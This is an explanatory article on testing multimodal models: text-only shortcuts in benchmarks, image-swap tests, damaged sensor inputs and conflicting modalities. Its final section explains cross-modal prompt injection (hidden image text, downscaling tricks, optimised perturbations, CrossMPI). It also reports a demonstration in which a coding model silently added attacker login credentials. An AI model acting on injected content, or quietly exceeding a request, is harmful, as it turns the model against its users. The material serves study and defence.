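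The chance level, c, has to match the question format. MMMU-Pro also has a ten-option version, according to Codesota's *MMMU-Pro* page, and with c at 10%, GPT-5.1's corrected score would be 0.57. Vellum listed the same 76.0% and 81.0% as the table when Gemini 3 came out. If those figures came from the ten-option version, the scores with and without images wouldn't be comparable. If one answer is correct more often than the others, c should be the score from always giving that answer.

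### Asking a model to guess

To find questions that can be answered without the image, benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 was less accurate on MMMU-Pro, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM in this "guess mode" than in "mirage mode", in which the model isn't told that the image is missing.

A designer who uses guess mode to filter questions will therefore keep some that a model can answer when the prompt doesn't mention the missing image. Naming the benchmark in the prompt also raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, perhaps because the model had learned the benchmark's patterns in training. So the score from any one prompt is a lower bound on what a model can do without the images, and it is safer to try several prompts and report the highest score.

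### A text-only model that beat radiologists

ReXVQA has about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on 160,000 chest X-ray examinations. Asadi and colleagues took Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model that can't accept images, and fine-tuned it on 100,000 of the public training questions without the X-rays. On the held-out test, the fine-tuned model outscored every frontier model in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that described the X-rays it had never received. The base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the questions.

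The comparison favours the small model, which was trained on 100,000 questions from the same source, while the radiologists had no such practice. The result shows that ReXVQA contains strong text patterns, but it does not show that the frontier models used them.

The small model's result also shows a limit of private tests, which Asadi and colleagues recommend. Keeping questions secret stops models from memorising the answers. The small model had never seen the held-out questions, but it did well on them because they followed the same patterns as the public ones, so a private test needs its own text-only check.

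### B-Clean and what it selects

Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean for comparing a set of models on an existing benchmark:

1. Run each model on the whole benchmark in mirage mode.
2. Delete every question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training questions and the deleted ones, then delete whatever it can answer too.
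4. Test all the models, with images, on the questions that remain.

B-Clean was applied, without step 3, to GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. It kept 240 of 1,042 questions from MicroVQA, 514 of 2,000 from MedXpertQA-MM and 428 of 1,730 from MMMU-Pro.

Step 2 also deletes questions that a model answered correctly by luck. Someone guessing among five options is wrong 80% of the time, so three independent guessers are all wrong on 0.8³ = 51.2% of questions. With three guessers, step 2 would therefore delete 48.8% of a benchmark even if every question needed its image. The actual figure for MicroVQA was 77.0%. Adding models makes the problem worse, since ten guessers would lead to 89% being deleted.

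The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many questions B-Clean removed even though they need their images. The estimate assumes that all 240 remaining MicroVQA questions need theirs. If the models guessed independently, the benchmark originally had about 240 / 0.512 = 469 such questions, or 45% of the total, and B-Clean removed about 229 of them. If all three models always made the same guess, it originally had 240 / 0.8 = 300, and B-Clean removed 60. The true number removed is probably between these two figures, because models trained on similar data tend to make similar guesses.

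B-Clean also selects questions that the tested models get wrong. A model that ignores images and always gives the same answer to the same question would score zero in step 4, worse than guessing, because step 2 deletes every question it got right. GPT-5.1 may show this effect, since it scored 15.4% with images on the remaining MicroVQA questions, below the chance level of 20%. That is about 37 correct answers, compared with 48 expected from guessing. Guessing would score that low about one time in 20, so the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

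Scores can fall after cleaning even if the text contains no clues. Suppose a model reads 60% of the images correctly and guesses on the rest with a 20% chance of being right, for a score of 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 68%. If it makes the same guesses without the images, B-Clean deletes the questions it guesses correctly and its score drops to 60%. A lower score after cleaning is therefore weak evidence that the original score came from text.

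High scores after cleaning are more informative. The three models got all of the remaining MMMU-Pro questions wrong without images but scored between 67.1% and 72.8% with images, so they must have been using the images for many of those questions.

B-Clean is less useful for ranking models. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on two of the three benchmarks, but by margins of only about 5 and 10 questions. The method also favours models that refuse to answer without an image, because a refusal in step 1 never removes a question.

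Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that B-Clean can miss compromised questions, and that its scores are relative and apply only to the models being compared. When Ben-Levi and colleagues used B-Clean's criterion to label replies that relied on the image, their probes became much less accurate. This evidence is indirect, but it makes sense because a model that answers wrongly without an image may still ignore the image when it has one.

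Repeated runs would reduce the role of luck. *MMGist* (2026) sampled eight text-only responses per question and found an average accuracy of 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams. A model guessing at random among four options has a 25% chance of answering correctly on one try, but only a 2.7% chance of answering correctly on at least five of eight. Repeated runs don't help when a model makes the same lucky guess every time, for instance because it always picks the most common disease.

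### Comparing a filter with random deletion

Deleting questions changes a benchmark even if they are chosen arbitrarily, so a filter needs a control. Brown and colleagues compare their filter with deleting the same number of questions at random.

One way to find suspect questions is to split the test into five parts, fine-tune a text-only model on four of them and score it on the fifth, repeating this until every question has a score from a model that didn't train on it. The improvement over the same model before fine-tuning shows how much it can learn from patterns in the text. On VSI-Bench the score rose from 24.7 to 42.7, and on CV-Bench, another visual test built from templates, from 47.3 to 60.3. On MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, the score barely changed (34.2 to 33.6), although GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without images, apparently by using general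 knowledge.

Brown and colleagues then used hand-written rules to delete 54% of the questions in VSI-Bench. For a model fine-tuned on similar questions, this widened the gap between its scores with and without video from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Deleting questions at random left the gap at 12.4 points, and an automated version of the filter widened it to between 14.1 and 14.7. On MMMU, their filter did no better than random deletion, so this approach works for repetitive patterns but not for questions that a model can answer from general knowledge without the image.

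Tests of abstention need the same checks. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) reports that a classifier given only the text could perfectly separate answerable from unanswerable questions in one part of the MM-UPD benchmark. A model could do well on that part by learning to refuse based on the wording alone.

### Swapping the image instead of removing it

Without an image, a model's accuracy depends partly on its default answer. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested eight systems on yes-or-no questions about X-rays. When they replaced the X-ray with random noise or a photo of a cat, three of the multimodal systems output "no" every time they answered a question about whether a finding was present. Their accuracy therefore equaled the share of those questions whose correct answer was "no".

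The main test instead substitutes another patient's X-ray. In an opposite-label swap, the new patient has the finding if the first one didn't, or the reverse, so the right answer changes. In a same-label swap, only the patient changes. Among the questions that a system originally got right, Lotfinia and colleagues calculate

swap score = share of answers changed by opposite-label swaps − share changed by same-label swaps

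The paper calls this score the swap specificity premium. A system that ignores the image scores 0, whatever its default answer, and one that reads it perfectly scores 100.

| System | Opposite-label changes | Same-label changes | Swap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 59.5% | 17.7% | 41.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 53.6% | 22.3% | 30.9 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 53.5% | 23.9% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4% | 25.7% | 22.7 |
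| Mistral Small 4 | 15.0% | 13.6% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |

(Gemma's score isn't exactly the difference because a few cases are missing from one of the swaps.) LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to everything. Mistral's answers did change with the image, but about as often when the right answer stayed the same as when it changed.

The other systems may have kept many of their answers because they misread the second X-ray, not because they ignored it. RAD-DINO is a classifier that receives no question text, so it can only use the image, yet it kept about 40% of its correct answers when the X-ray was swapped for one with the opposite label.

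The choice of questions mattered as much as the choice of system. On 452 questions where the finding was always present, answering "yes" every time would have scored 100%, and a text-only model scored 91.8%, ahead of Gemma 4. On a balanced set of 200 questions, two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, and no system scored above 73.0%.

Swapping the image also works for multiple-choice questions. For 40 questions, Gu, Fu and colleagues replaced the image with one that made a wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they read as a sign of brittle visual shortcuts. But a model that ignored the image would give the same answer both times, so its two scores could add up to at most 100%. GPT-5's add up to 135%, so its answer depended on the image for at least 35% of the questions. The researchers acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder to read.

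Some benchmarks include swapped images by design. VQA v2, from 2017, pairs each question with complementary images that have different answers, and *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) similarly pairs original images with altered ones, from everyday objects to brain scans. A model that ignores the image gets no credit if the scoring requires correct answers for both versions.

A swapped X-ray differs from the original in many ways besides the finding, such as tubes, wires and other diseases, so a narrower test changes only the evidence. When Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the area a radiologist had marked, the three multimodal systems with clearly positive swap scores changed 17.5% to 33.5% of their correct answers. They changed only 3% to 10% when a black rectangle of the same size was placed in a corner.

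Erasing the finding and filling in the gap makes the edited image look more natural. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) did this with medical images, and nine frontier models still reported between 41.1% and 61.6% of the erased findings. However, automatic editing can leave signs of disease behind, so a model that still reports the finding may be right. Physicians therefore need to check the edited images before anyone counts these answers as errors.

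## Testing damaged and contradictory inputs

Swapping or erasing an image shows whether a model uses it. In everyday use, the right image is often dark, blurred, heavily compressed or badly cropped. Microphones pick up noise, video loses frames, and two sensors can drift out of sync, so that each works but they record different moments. A faulty input can do more harm than a missing one because the model may keep relying on it.

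### How a bad X-ray can be worse than none

Suppose 100 patients have notes that suggest a 70% chance of pneumonia, and 70 of them have it. On a sharp X-ray, the lungs look clear in 15% of patients with pneumonia and 90% of patients without it. A clear-looking X-ray therefore divides the odds of pneumonia by 6 (0.90 / 0.15) and lowers the probability from 70% to 28%.

Now a fault blurs all 100 X-rays so badly that none shows any sign of pneumonia. The X-rays no longer carry any information, so the probability of pneumonia should stay at 70%. But a model that doesn't detect the blur still divides the odds by 6, so it answers "no pneumonia" for everyone and is right 30 times out of 100. It would have been right 70 times with no X-rays, by answering "pneumonia" for everyone, and about 87 times with sharp ones.

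### Running the test

1. List the kinds of damage the system is likely to meet, and apply them to the raw input, before any resizing or other preprocessing.
2. Check that the right answer survives. If cropping removes the fracture, the right answer becomes "I can't tell", and the case tests abstention instead of accuracy.
3. Apply each kind of damage at several severities, including mild ones, and change nothing else.
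4. At each severity, record accuracy, stated confidence and how often the model declines to answer.
5. Remove the input completely, run the test again, and draw that score as a horizontal line on the same graph.

If accuracy with a damaged input falls below accuracy without that input, the system would do better to discard it. If the system's confidence stays level while its accuracy falls, users get no warning that its answers have become less reliable.

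The same procedure works for sensor faults. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) blocks between 0% and 90% of a car's LiDAR while the camera stays clean. *UP-Fuse* (2026) rotates one sensor's assumed position by up to 5 degrees, and *MambaFusion* (2025) tests its model on camera and LiDAR data with mismatched timestamps. It makes sense to test lost video frames both by deleting frames and by repeating the last good one, since a frozen picture may give the model no sign that anything is wrong.

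The horizontal line also helps interpret a curve that stays flat. Palo and colleagues damaged one input at a time in their model for detecting an enlarged heart and, in separate tests, removed each input. The table gives the AUROC.

| Input | All inputs clean | This input severely damaged | This input removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 0.758 | 0.757 | 0.685 |
| ECG | 0.758 | 0.745 | 0.728 |
| Laboratory values | 0.758 | 0.769 | 0.766 |

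Damaging the X-ray or the laboratory values made little difference. Both results would look like robustness without the last column, which shows that the model needs the X-ray but gained nothing from the laboratory values. The blur left intact whatever the model was using in the X-ray. Replacing the laboratory values with random numbers couldn't make its performance worse because it wasn't benefiting from them.

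### Damaged images in vision-language models

Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested nine open models, including versions of Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3, on 133 combinations of damage and severity. They used 869 questions from MMBench, where removing the images cost 46.7 points on average, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, where it cost 11.9. They measured each loss as a share of what the image contributes:

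relative corruption error = (clean accuracy − damaged accuracy) / (clean accuracy − accuracy without the image)

At 100%, a damaged image is worth no more than a missing one.

How bad an image looked was a poor guide to how much the damage lowered scores. On MMBench, a severe loss of brightness lowered scores by 1.6 points, while mild "glass blur", which scrambles neighbouring pixels, lowered them by 8.1. Severe upsampling, a resizing fault, removed 65.6% of the images' contribution. Saxena and colleagues suggest that moving pixels around disrupts the small patches that image encoders work on, while darkening or compressing an image leaves its shapes in place. Mild glass blur also did more harm than severe glass blur, so testing only at the highest severity can miss the worst result.

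Some of the other findings are weaker. Turning images upside down lowered MMBench scores by 10.3 points, inverting the colours by 10.1 and mirroring by 6.9, but the answer key stayed the same, so a model that reads a mirrored photo correctly will get "what is on the left?" wrong. Two kinds of damage also scored above 100%, meaning they lowered accuracy more than removing the image did. Both results were for Qwen3-VL-4B on MMMU-Pro, where removing the images lowered accuracy by only 7.1 points and the worst damage lowered it by 7.4, a difference of one or two questions.

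Results on compression differ between studies. It mostly did little harm to the models in *VLM-RobustBench*, but *Evaluating Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Noisy Conditions* (Velayuthan and Tavakkoli, 2025) found that JPEG compression and motion blur greatly lowered performance. Its tests included writing captions, which may depend more on fine detail than answering multiple-choice questions does. A developer therefore can't assume compression is harmless without testing it on the system's own task.

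### Whether confidence falls with accuracy

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested two small open models on 100 photos of food, each with four possible names. It simulated six faults of phone photos, each at three severities. Qwen2-VL-2B scored at least 87% on everything except dark images. Cutting the brightness to 15% and adding noise reduced its accuracy from 99% to 22%, about what guessing would give. Its stated confidence fell by only 3 points, to 87%.

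Developers who run their own model can instead use the average probability it assigned to the tokens in its answer. In most conditions, this separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC above 0.9, while stated confidence was often no better than chance. Some of these scores are based on very few mistakes, with only one on the clean photos. The result for severe glare is more informative because the model made 13 mistakes. Token probability scored 0.91 there, compared with 0.69 for stated confidence. But in severe darkness, where a warning mattered most, token probability scored only 0.62.

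Adjusting the stated confidence afterwards didn't help either. Ferdous fitted a correction on clean photos, and in severe darkness it widened the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.65 to 0.76. Training may not be enough to fix this. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) changed parts of the written reasoning of Qwen3-VL-8B and checked whether its stated confidence in what it saw changed too. The confidence stayed nearly the same in 64–73% of cases, and in 70–79% after training meant to make it more accurate.

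### Sound and video damaged together

Rain affects a camera and a microphone at the same time. *AVROBUSTBENCH* (Maharana, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2025) includes 15 faults that affect both sound and picture, each at five severities. Besides rain, they include crowds, smoke with sirens, and compression of both channels. The table gives accuracy on the VGGSound dataset at the highest severity for CAV-MAE, a model that classifies clips from their sound and picture.

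| Damaged input | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% | – |
| Video | 56.0% | 9.5 points |
| Sound | 50.5% | 15.0 points |
| Both | 35.5% | 30.0 points |

The separate losses add up to 24.5 points, less than the 30 points lost when both inputs were damaged together. A clean input can partly make up for a damaged one, so tests that damage one input at a time underestimate the effect of bad weather. The benchmark doesn't cover lost video frames, and CAV-MAE uses only one frame per clip.

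### Sensor failure in driving

In *SB-BEVFusion*, Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) tested systems that detect cars, pedestrians and other objects from six cameras and a LiDAR. BEVFusion, an established design, joins the features from both sensor types on an overhead map. SB-BEVFusion averages them instead, and it is trained on a mix of cases with both sensor types, only the LiDAR and only the cameras. UniBEV is a third design. The table gives the nuScenes detection score, where 1 is perfect.

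| Condition | BEVFusion | UniBEV | SB-BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors clean | 0.703 | 0.685 | 0.697 |
| Cameras missing | 0.536 | 0.653 | 0.696 |
| LiDAR missing | 0.107 | 0.424 | 0.244 |
| Severe "camera fog" | 0.345 | 0.365 | 0.357 |
| Severe motion blur | 0.499 | 0.443 | 0.520 |
| Sensors severely misaligned in space | 0.424 | 0.449 | 0.441 |
| Sensors severely out of step in time | 0.468 | 0.465 | 0.471 |
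| LiDAR severely thinned | 0.305 | 0.398 | 0.319 |

BEVFusion did much better with no cameras than in severe fog, but Essl and colleagues don't say whether the simulated fog also affected the LiDAR. If it did, the comparison exaggerates the harm from foggy cameras. UniBEV is a clearer example because thinning affects only the LiDAR data. It scored 0.398 with badly thinned LiDAR data and 0.424 with no LiDAR at all, a small difference.

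Training with missing sensors did little to help SB-BEVFusion handle damaged ones. The training raised its score without cameras almost to its score with both sensors, but in severe fog the model scored only 0.012 higher than BEVFusion. This is probably because the system skips a camera only when it is marked as missing. A fogged camera still counts as present, so the system gives its features the same weight as the LiDAR's when it averages them.

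The choice of summary score can also change which design looks best. Essl and colleagues divide each score on damaged inputs by the score on clean inputs, and by this measure averaging beat a version with cross-attention. But across the 15 damaged conditions, the cross-attention version had the higher mean detection score, 0.536 against 0.532. Dividing by the clean score favours a system with a lower clean score, so a report should give the raw scores too.

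### Requests that contradict the image

Two undamaged inputs can still contradict each other, which researchers call modality conflict. *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies questions that assume something false about a photo. One example is "What color is the ball?" for a photo of a dog surfing, with no ball in it. Other questions misstate an object's attributes or the relationship between two objects. GPT-4o-mini rewrote questions about real photos to create the conflicts, and people checked the results. The dataset, MMMC, has 20,000 items, 2,000 of them for testing.

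They compared three remedies. The first was a prompt telling the model to check that the image contains what the question mentions. The second was fine-tuning on 10,000 example answers. The third was reinforcement learning on 1,000 examples, with a reward of +1 for a reply that matched the reference answer in meaning and −1 for one that didn't. The table shows the share of replies that accepted the false assumption, as judged by GPT-4o.

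| Model | Original | Prompt | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 57.0% | – | – |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 70.6% | 69.5% | 70.3% | 57.2% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 83.6% | 84.7% | 52.3% | 29.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 67.0% | 50.0% | 42.8% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 40.6% | 60.0% | 32.8% | 16.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 48.0% | 37.4% | 32.0% | 20.5% |

Reinforcement learning had the lowest rate for every model it was used on but was also the least stable. Longer training made models collapse, which is why Zhang and colleagues used so few examples. InstructBLIP began to write long, repetitive replies and lost about three quarters of its score on two other benchmarks, so its lower rate isn't a real improvement. Qwen2-VL-7B kept nearly all of its general ability. Checking general ability matters because every MMMC question contains a conflict, so a model that always denied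 the premise would get a perfect score.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested a broader set of flawed requests on 654 images. Some requests referred to an absent object, such as a frying pan on an empty stove, and others relied on contradictory facts in a screenshot. The rest were ambiguous or impossible to carry out. OpenAI's o3 dealt with the hidden problem in 31.5% of cases and GPT-4o in 35.4%. When Yan and colleagues asked directly about the problem with a yes-or-no question, o3's score rose to 83.5% and GPT-4o's to 65.1%. They conclude that models often have the necessary skills but go along with the request.

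The direct questions are weaker evidence than they seem, because all the questions in a category may have had the same right answer. The totals for "yes" and "no" answers, 300 and 354, exactly match the combined sizes of two pairs of categories, which suggests this. A model that leaned towards "no" would then do very well on absent objects and very badly on contradictions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 96% on absent objects and 3% on contradictions. Even GPT-4o scored only 28.7% on contradictions, so it may not have recognised them at all.

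Asking the models to reason in writing first gives better evidence. GPT-4o identified the problem in its written reasoning in 40.9% of cases, but in its final answer in only 17.7%. Both models are now old, but a tester can run the same comparison on any system whose reasoning is visible.

### When it is reasonable to believe the text

When inputs conflict, models often follow the text. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025) tested 47 models on pictures of an object with a conflicting word written on them. The models named the word correctly 82.0% of the time and the object 72.1%, and 35 of them clearly did better on the word. Both were in the image, so this shows a preference for writing, not for the text input. But when *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2025) paired a photo of a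 dog with the caption "A photo of a cat", some models favoured the caption and others the image, even when the question specified which to report.

Following the text can be sensible if it is the better source. Suppose the text and the image each support one of two answers, their errors are independent, and they are right with probabilities t and v. When they disagree,

odds that the text is right = [t / (1 − t)] / [v / (1 − v)]

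If t is 0.95 and v is 0.80, the odds that the text is right are 19 to 4, or an 83% chance. If blur lowers v to 0.60, the chance rises to 93%. If a sharp image raises v to 0.99, the chance falls to 16%. A model that still follows the text in that last case is biased.

A test with one fixed level of conflict can't show whether a model favours a source out of bias or because that source is more reliable. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) damaged the text and the image independently and found that models shifted between them as their reliability changed. It attributes what earlier work called "blind faith in text" largely to stronger evidence in the text, though bias can add to this effect or offset it. *Which Source Wins?* (2026) similarly makes either source harder to read over four levels while keeping the conflict the same.

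This also fits a finding in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), where models stopped correcting a wrong count in the prompt as the number of objects grew. Counting many objects is harder, so the prompt becomes more credible relative to the model's own count. But if the user asked what the picture shows, a model that can't count the objects should say so instead of repeating the user's number.

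### Remedies and how they fail

Before an input reaches the model, software can measure brightness and sharpness, compare timestamps and check sensor alignment, then ask for a new photo or mark the input as missing. Ferdous recommends such a check for dark images because no confidence score flagged them. These checks will miss damage that looks mild but causes model errors, such as glass blur, so their thresholds should come from the model's own severity curves. Checking each input separately also can't detect a conflict between two sharp, well-lit inputs.

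**Weighting inputs by estimated reliability.** The system of Palo and colleagues combines its inputs as

fused estimate = Σ rᵢ·τᵢ·μᵢ / (1 + Σ rᵢ·τᵢ)

Here μᵢ is the estimate from input i, τᵢ is its precision (higher when the estimate is more certain), and rᵢ is the learned trust weight. Missing inputs drop out of both sums. Under severe noise, which was absent from training, the ECG's precision and trust weight both rose, and their average product rose from 0.123 to 0.230. With the other inputs at their usual averages, the ECG's share of the total grew from about 7% to 12%. Developers should plot the weights against severity for types of damage absent from training, and should not rely on the weights if they rise with severity.

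One weight per sensor can also be too coarse. *SARFusion* (2026) points out that the more reliable sensor can differ between objects in the same scene, depending on their distance and what blocks the view, so it selects camera, LiDAR or both for each object.

**Training on damaged data** teaches a model to cope with the damage it has practised on, but *SARFusion* notes that many robust methods focus on a predefined list of faults. A fair test therefore includes kinds of damage that were left out of training. Updating a model while it is in use can make it less accurate. TENT, a method that adjusts a model to make its predictions on incoming data more certain, lowered CAV-MAE's average accuracy on the damaged VGGSound clips from 35.5% to 19.1%, and from 20.4% to 1.0% on those with Gaussian noise. If the predictions are wrong, making them more certain reinforces the mistakes. AV2C, a method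 from Maharana and colleagues that gives more weight to clips where the model is already fairly certain, raised the average to 44.1%, still far below the 65.5% on clean clips.

**Asking the user.** When Yan and colleagues let the models ask a clarifying question, GPT-4o asked one in 52% of cases and o3 in 14%. Nearly all of these questions concerned the real problem. When the prompt required a question, 96% of GPT-4o's and 95% of o3's were relevant. Every request in the test was flawed, so the study doesn't show how often the models would ask unnecessary questions about sound requests. A driving system can't wait for an answer, so it needs a fallback such as slowing down or relying on the sensors that still work.

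## Testing and limiting hostile content in images and audio

In cross-modal prompt injection, an attacker places instructions or perturbations in an image or sound to make a model depart from its user's request. If the model is an assistant that reads email, edits files or spends money, the attack can redirect those actions, whereas a damaged image usually leads to a wrong answer.

### Why content in an image can act as a command

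Like Gemma 3, most assistants convert an image into the kind of vectors that the language model uses for words, then join them to the user's prompt. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*, write the combined sequence as

e = [eᵥ ; eₚ]

Here eᵥ holds the vectors from the image and eₚ holds those from the prompt. The language model computes its reply from all of e. If a user asks for a summary of a web page that includes a picture of the words "forward this file", the model receives those words in the same sequence as the user's request, and nothing about the vectors reliably shows that someone else wrote them.

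Developers use special tokens to mark where the user's turn starts and where content from a tool starts, and they train the model to give the user's instructions priority. But following those tokens is a learned behavior, which an unusual input can disrupt. A processor can enforce a stricter rule by blocking the execution of anything in a region of memory marked as data, whatever the data contains.

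A model that ignored all writing in images would fail at ordinary tasks. People photograph homework, to-do lists and error messages and ask an assistant to act on them. Whether the model should follow the words in a picture depends on who supplied it and what the user wanted, and the model can't establish either from the image alone.

### Who attacks, and what they can gain

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of prompt injection. In a direct attack, the user tries to override the developer's instructions. In an indirect attack, the hostile content comes from a third party and the user is usually the victim. Indirect attacks matter more for agents, because agents open material their users have never seen. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who report on a large public competition in indirect injection, list emails, documents and code repositories among the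 sources.

The damage depends on what the agent is allowed to do. An assistant that only describes pictures can mislead its user but can't move their money. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, any agent that can both read private data and act for the user is exposed. Its example is an email with hidden text requesting a month of internal messages. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without knowing which owners use an agent.

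Attackers also differ in their aims and their knowledge. An attacker may want to steal private data, obtain a payment, plant a hidden flaw in a program or just make the system fail. An attacker with the model's weights can calculate how each pixel affects the output. One without them has to experiment on the live system or prepare the attack on a similar public model. Testers should state which of these attackers a test represents, since a system can resist one and fail against another.

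### Ways to hide an instruction

The simplest attack is readable text, such as a sign or a line in a screenshot that addresses the model. Anyone who looks at the image will see the text, but an agent may open hundreds of files during a task without anyone looking at them.

A person can look at an image and still miss text that is tiny or almost the same colour as its background. The model may be able to read text that is too faint for a person to see, because its image encoder works from the numerical values of the pixels.

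Resizing can also reveal hidden content. Most systems shrink large images before encoding them. Reducing a picture from 3,584 pixels across to the 896 that Gemma 3's encoder uses leaves one pixel for every 16 in the original, and the simplest method keeps one pixel from each block of 16 and discards the rest. An attacker can therefore make a picture that looks harmless at full size but shows something else once it has shrunk. The security firm Trail of Bits demonstrated such an attack on several Google AI products in 2025. Showing users the shrunken version would let them check the same image that the model receives before approving it.

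Optimised pixel changes needn't contain any words. The attacker chooses a target output yₜ and searches for a small change δ to the image:

minimise L(f(xᵥ + δ, xₚ), yₜ), where no pixel changes by more than ε

Here xᵥ is the image, xₚ is the prompt, and L is the gap between the model's output and the target. The altered image may look identical to the original, so there is no hidden sentence for a person or a scanner to find.

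Audio has equivalents of most of these. A recording can contain an open spoken command, speech too quiet or too high-pitched for people to notice, or an optimised change to the waveform. In 2018, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner at Berkeley altered recordings so that the speech recogniser DeepSpeech transcribed them as phrases the researchers had chosen, even though the new versions were more than 99.9% similar to the originals. The changes stopped working when the recordings were played into a room through a loudspeaker, so a tester should try both uploaded files and sound picked up by a microphone.

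### From a label on an apple to coding assistants

In 2021, OpenAI researchers stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple. CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, classified the apple as an iPod. The researchers called this a typographic attack. CLIP can't follow commands, so the label could only mislead its classification. Reading text in images became more dangerous once developers connected image encoders to language models that do follow commands.

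By 2023, researchers at Cornell Tech had steered the replies of two open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT, by making optimised changes to images and sounds. After ChatGPT began to accept images that year, a user gave it a picture that looked blank but contained faint writing, and it replied by advertising a shop's sale.

Hostile content can do more harm when the model is an agent. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) reports a demonstration by the security company DeepKeep of a technique it named InkJect. DeepKeep put near-invisible instructions in an image in a public code repository. A developer then asked a model to add a simple information page to a website, using that repository as a reference. The model also added a login system with administrator credentials that would have given the attacker full access, without mentioning it.

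The affected models included GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5, all of which now have successors. Davison says that success rates varied between models but gives no figures, so the demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how often. DeepKeep also sells protection against such attacks. Even so, a single success is informative because the attacker can put one image where many developers will use it. An ordinary code review could have caught the login system, since nobody had asked for one.

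DeepKeep's technology chief also said that some models would refuse an instruction written as text but follow it in an image. If so, training models to resist written attacks doesn't fully protect them against the same attacks in images. That same month, *Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG, and AI fell for it* (Sood, 2026) reported that a harmless-looking image file could lead coding assistants to expose sensitive data.

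### CrossMPI and the user's own words

Earlier image attacks mostly changed what a model saw. Asked which animal is in a photo of a dog, the model might answer "cat", but it would still be answering the question. CrossMPI, the attack that Yang and colleagues published in May 2026, changes only the image and makes the model respond as if the user had asked for something else. In their notation, the attacker looks for a change Δᵥ such that

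M(xₚ, xᵥ + Δᵥ) = yₜ

where M is the model and yₜ is the output of a different task. The user's prompt, xₚ, stays exactly as it was.

Yang and colleagues reasoned that a model combines the request with the picture in its internal layers, so an attack on the encoder's output alone would miss this step. To find the layers responsible in MiniGPT-4, an open model from 2023, they showed it animal photos with the question "What is the animal in the picture?" and trained a small classifier on each layer's activations to identify the animal. They then tested the classifiers with a reworded question and with a different task. If a layer's classifier stayed accurate when only the wording changed but not when the task changed, they inferred that the layer combined the picture and the request.

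These were layers 13 to 15, in the middle of the model. Attacks on the middle layers also worked better than attacks on the last ones, which earlier methods had mostly targeted. Yang and colleagues explain that by the last layers, the model has already selected a task and is mostly turning that selection into words. The search also concentrates its changes on pixels near the photo's main subject, which makes the search problem smaller.

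Yang and colleagues report that the CrossMPI attack made models carry out the attacker's task in 66.36% of cases, compared with an average of about 17% for four earlier methods. In these black-box tests, the attacker prepares the image on public models and has no access to the target's weights.

However, this attacker knows both the original image and the exact words of the user's prompt. Someone who plants a picture on a website seldom knows what a visitor will ask, although requests such as "summarise this page" are easy to guess. Product tests should vary the user's wording, because an attack that works with only one phrasing is much less useful. The 66% figure doesn't predict how often the attack would work on a current commercial agent with trained defences.

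Treating text in images as data can't stop CrossMPI, because the only instruction is the user's own, and the model misinterprets it.

### When one hostile input overrules the others

A task-specific classifier doesn't follow commands, but an attacker can still change its answer through one of its inputs. Combining several inputs does not necessarily prevent this. In 2021, Karren Yang and colleagues tested systems for recognising actions, detecting objects and judging sentiment, and found that an attack on any single input could overcome correct information from the others.

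For example, suppose a disease starts at even odds, a clinical note multiplies the odds by 9, and blood tests multiply them by 4. The odds are then 36 to 1, or a probability of 97%. If an attacker alters the scan so that the model counts it as evidence of 3,000 to 1 against the disease, the odds fall to 36/3,000, and the probability to about 1%. This calculation would be correct if the scan really were that decisive, but it gives unlimited influence to a single source that an attacker may control.

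One remedy is to cap that influence. If no input may change the odds by more than a factor of 8, the result is 8 × 4 / 8 = 4 to 1, or 80%, and the system keeps the diagnosis. But the cap also weakens genuine evidence. Suppose an X-ray shows an obvious fracture, while the note and the physical examination each divide the odds of a fracture by four. With the cap, the odds are 8 / 16 = 1 to 2, or 33%, and the system misses the fracture.

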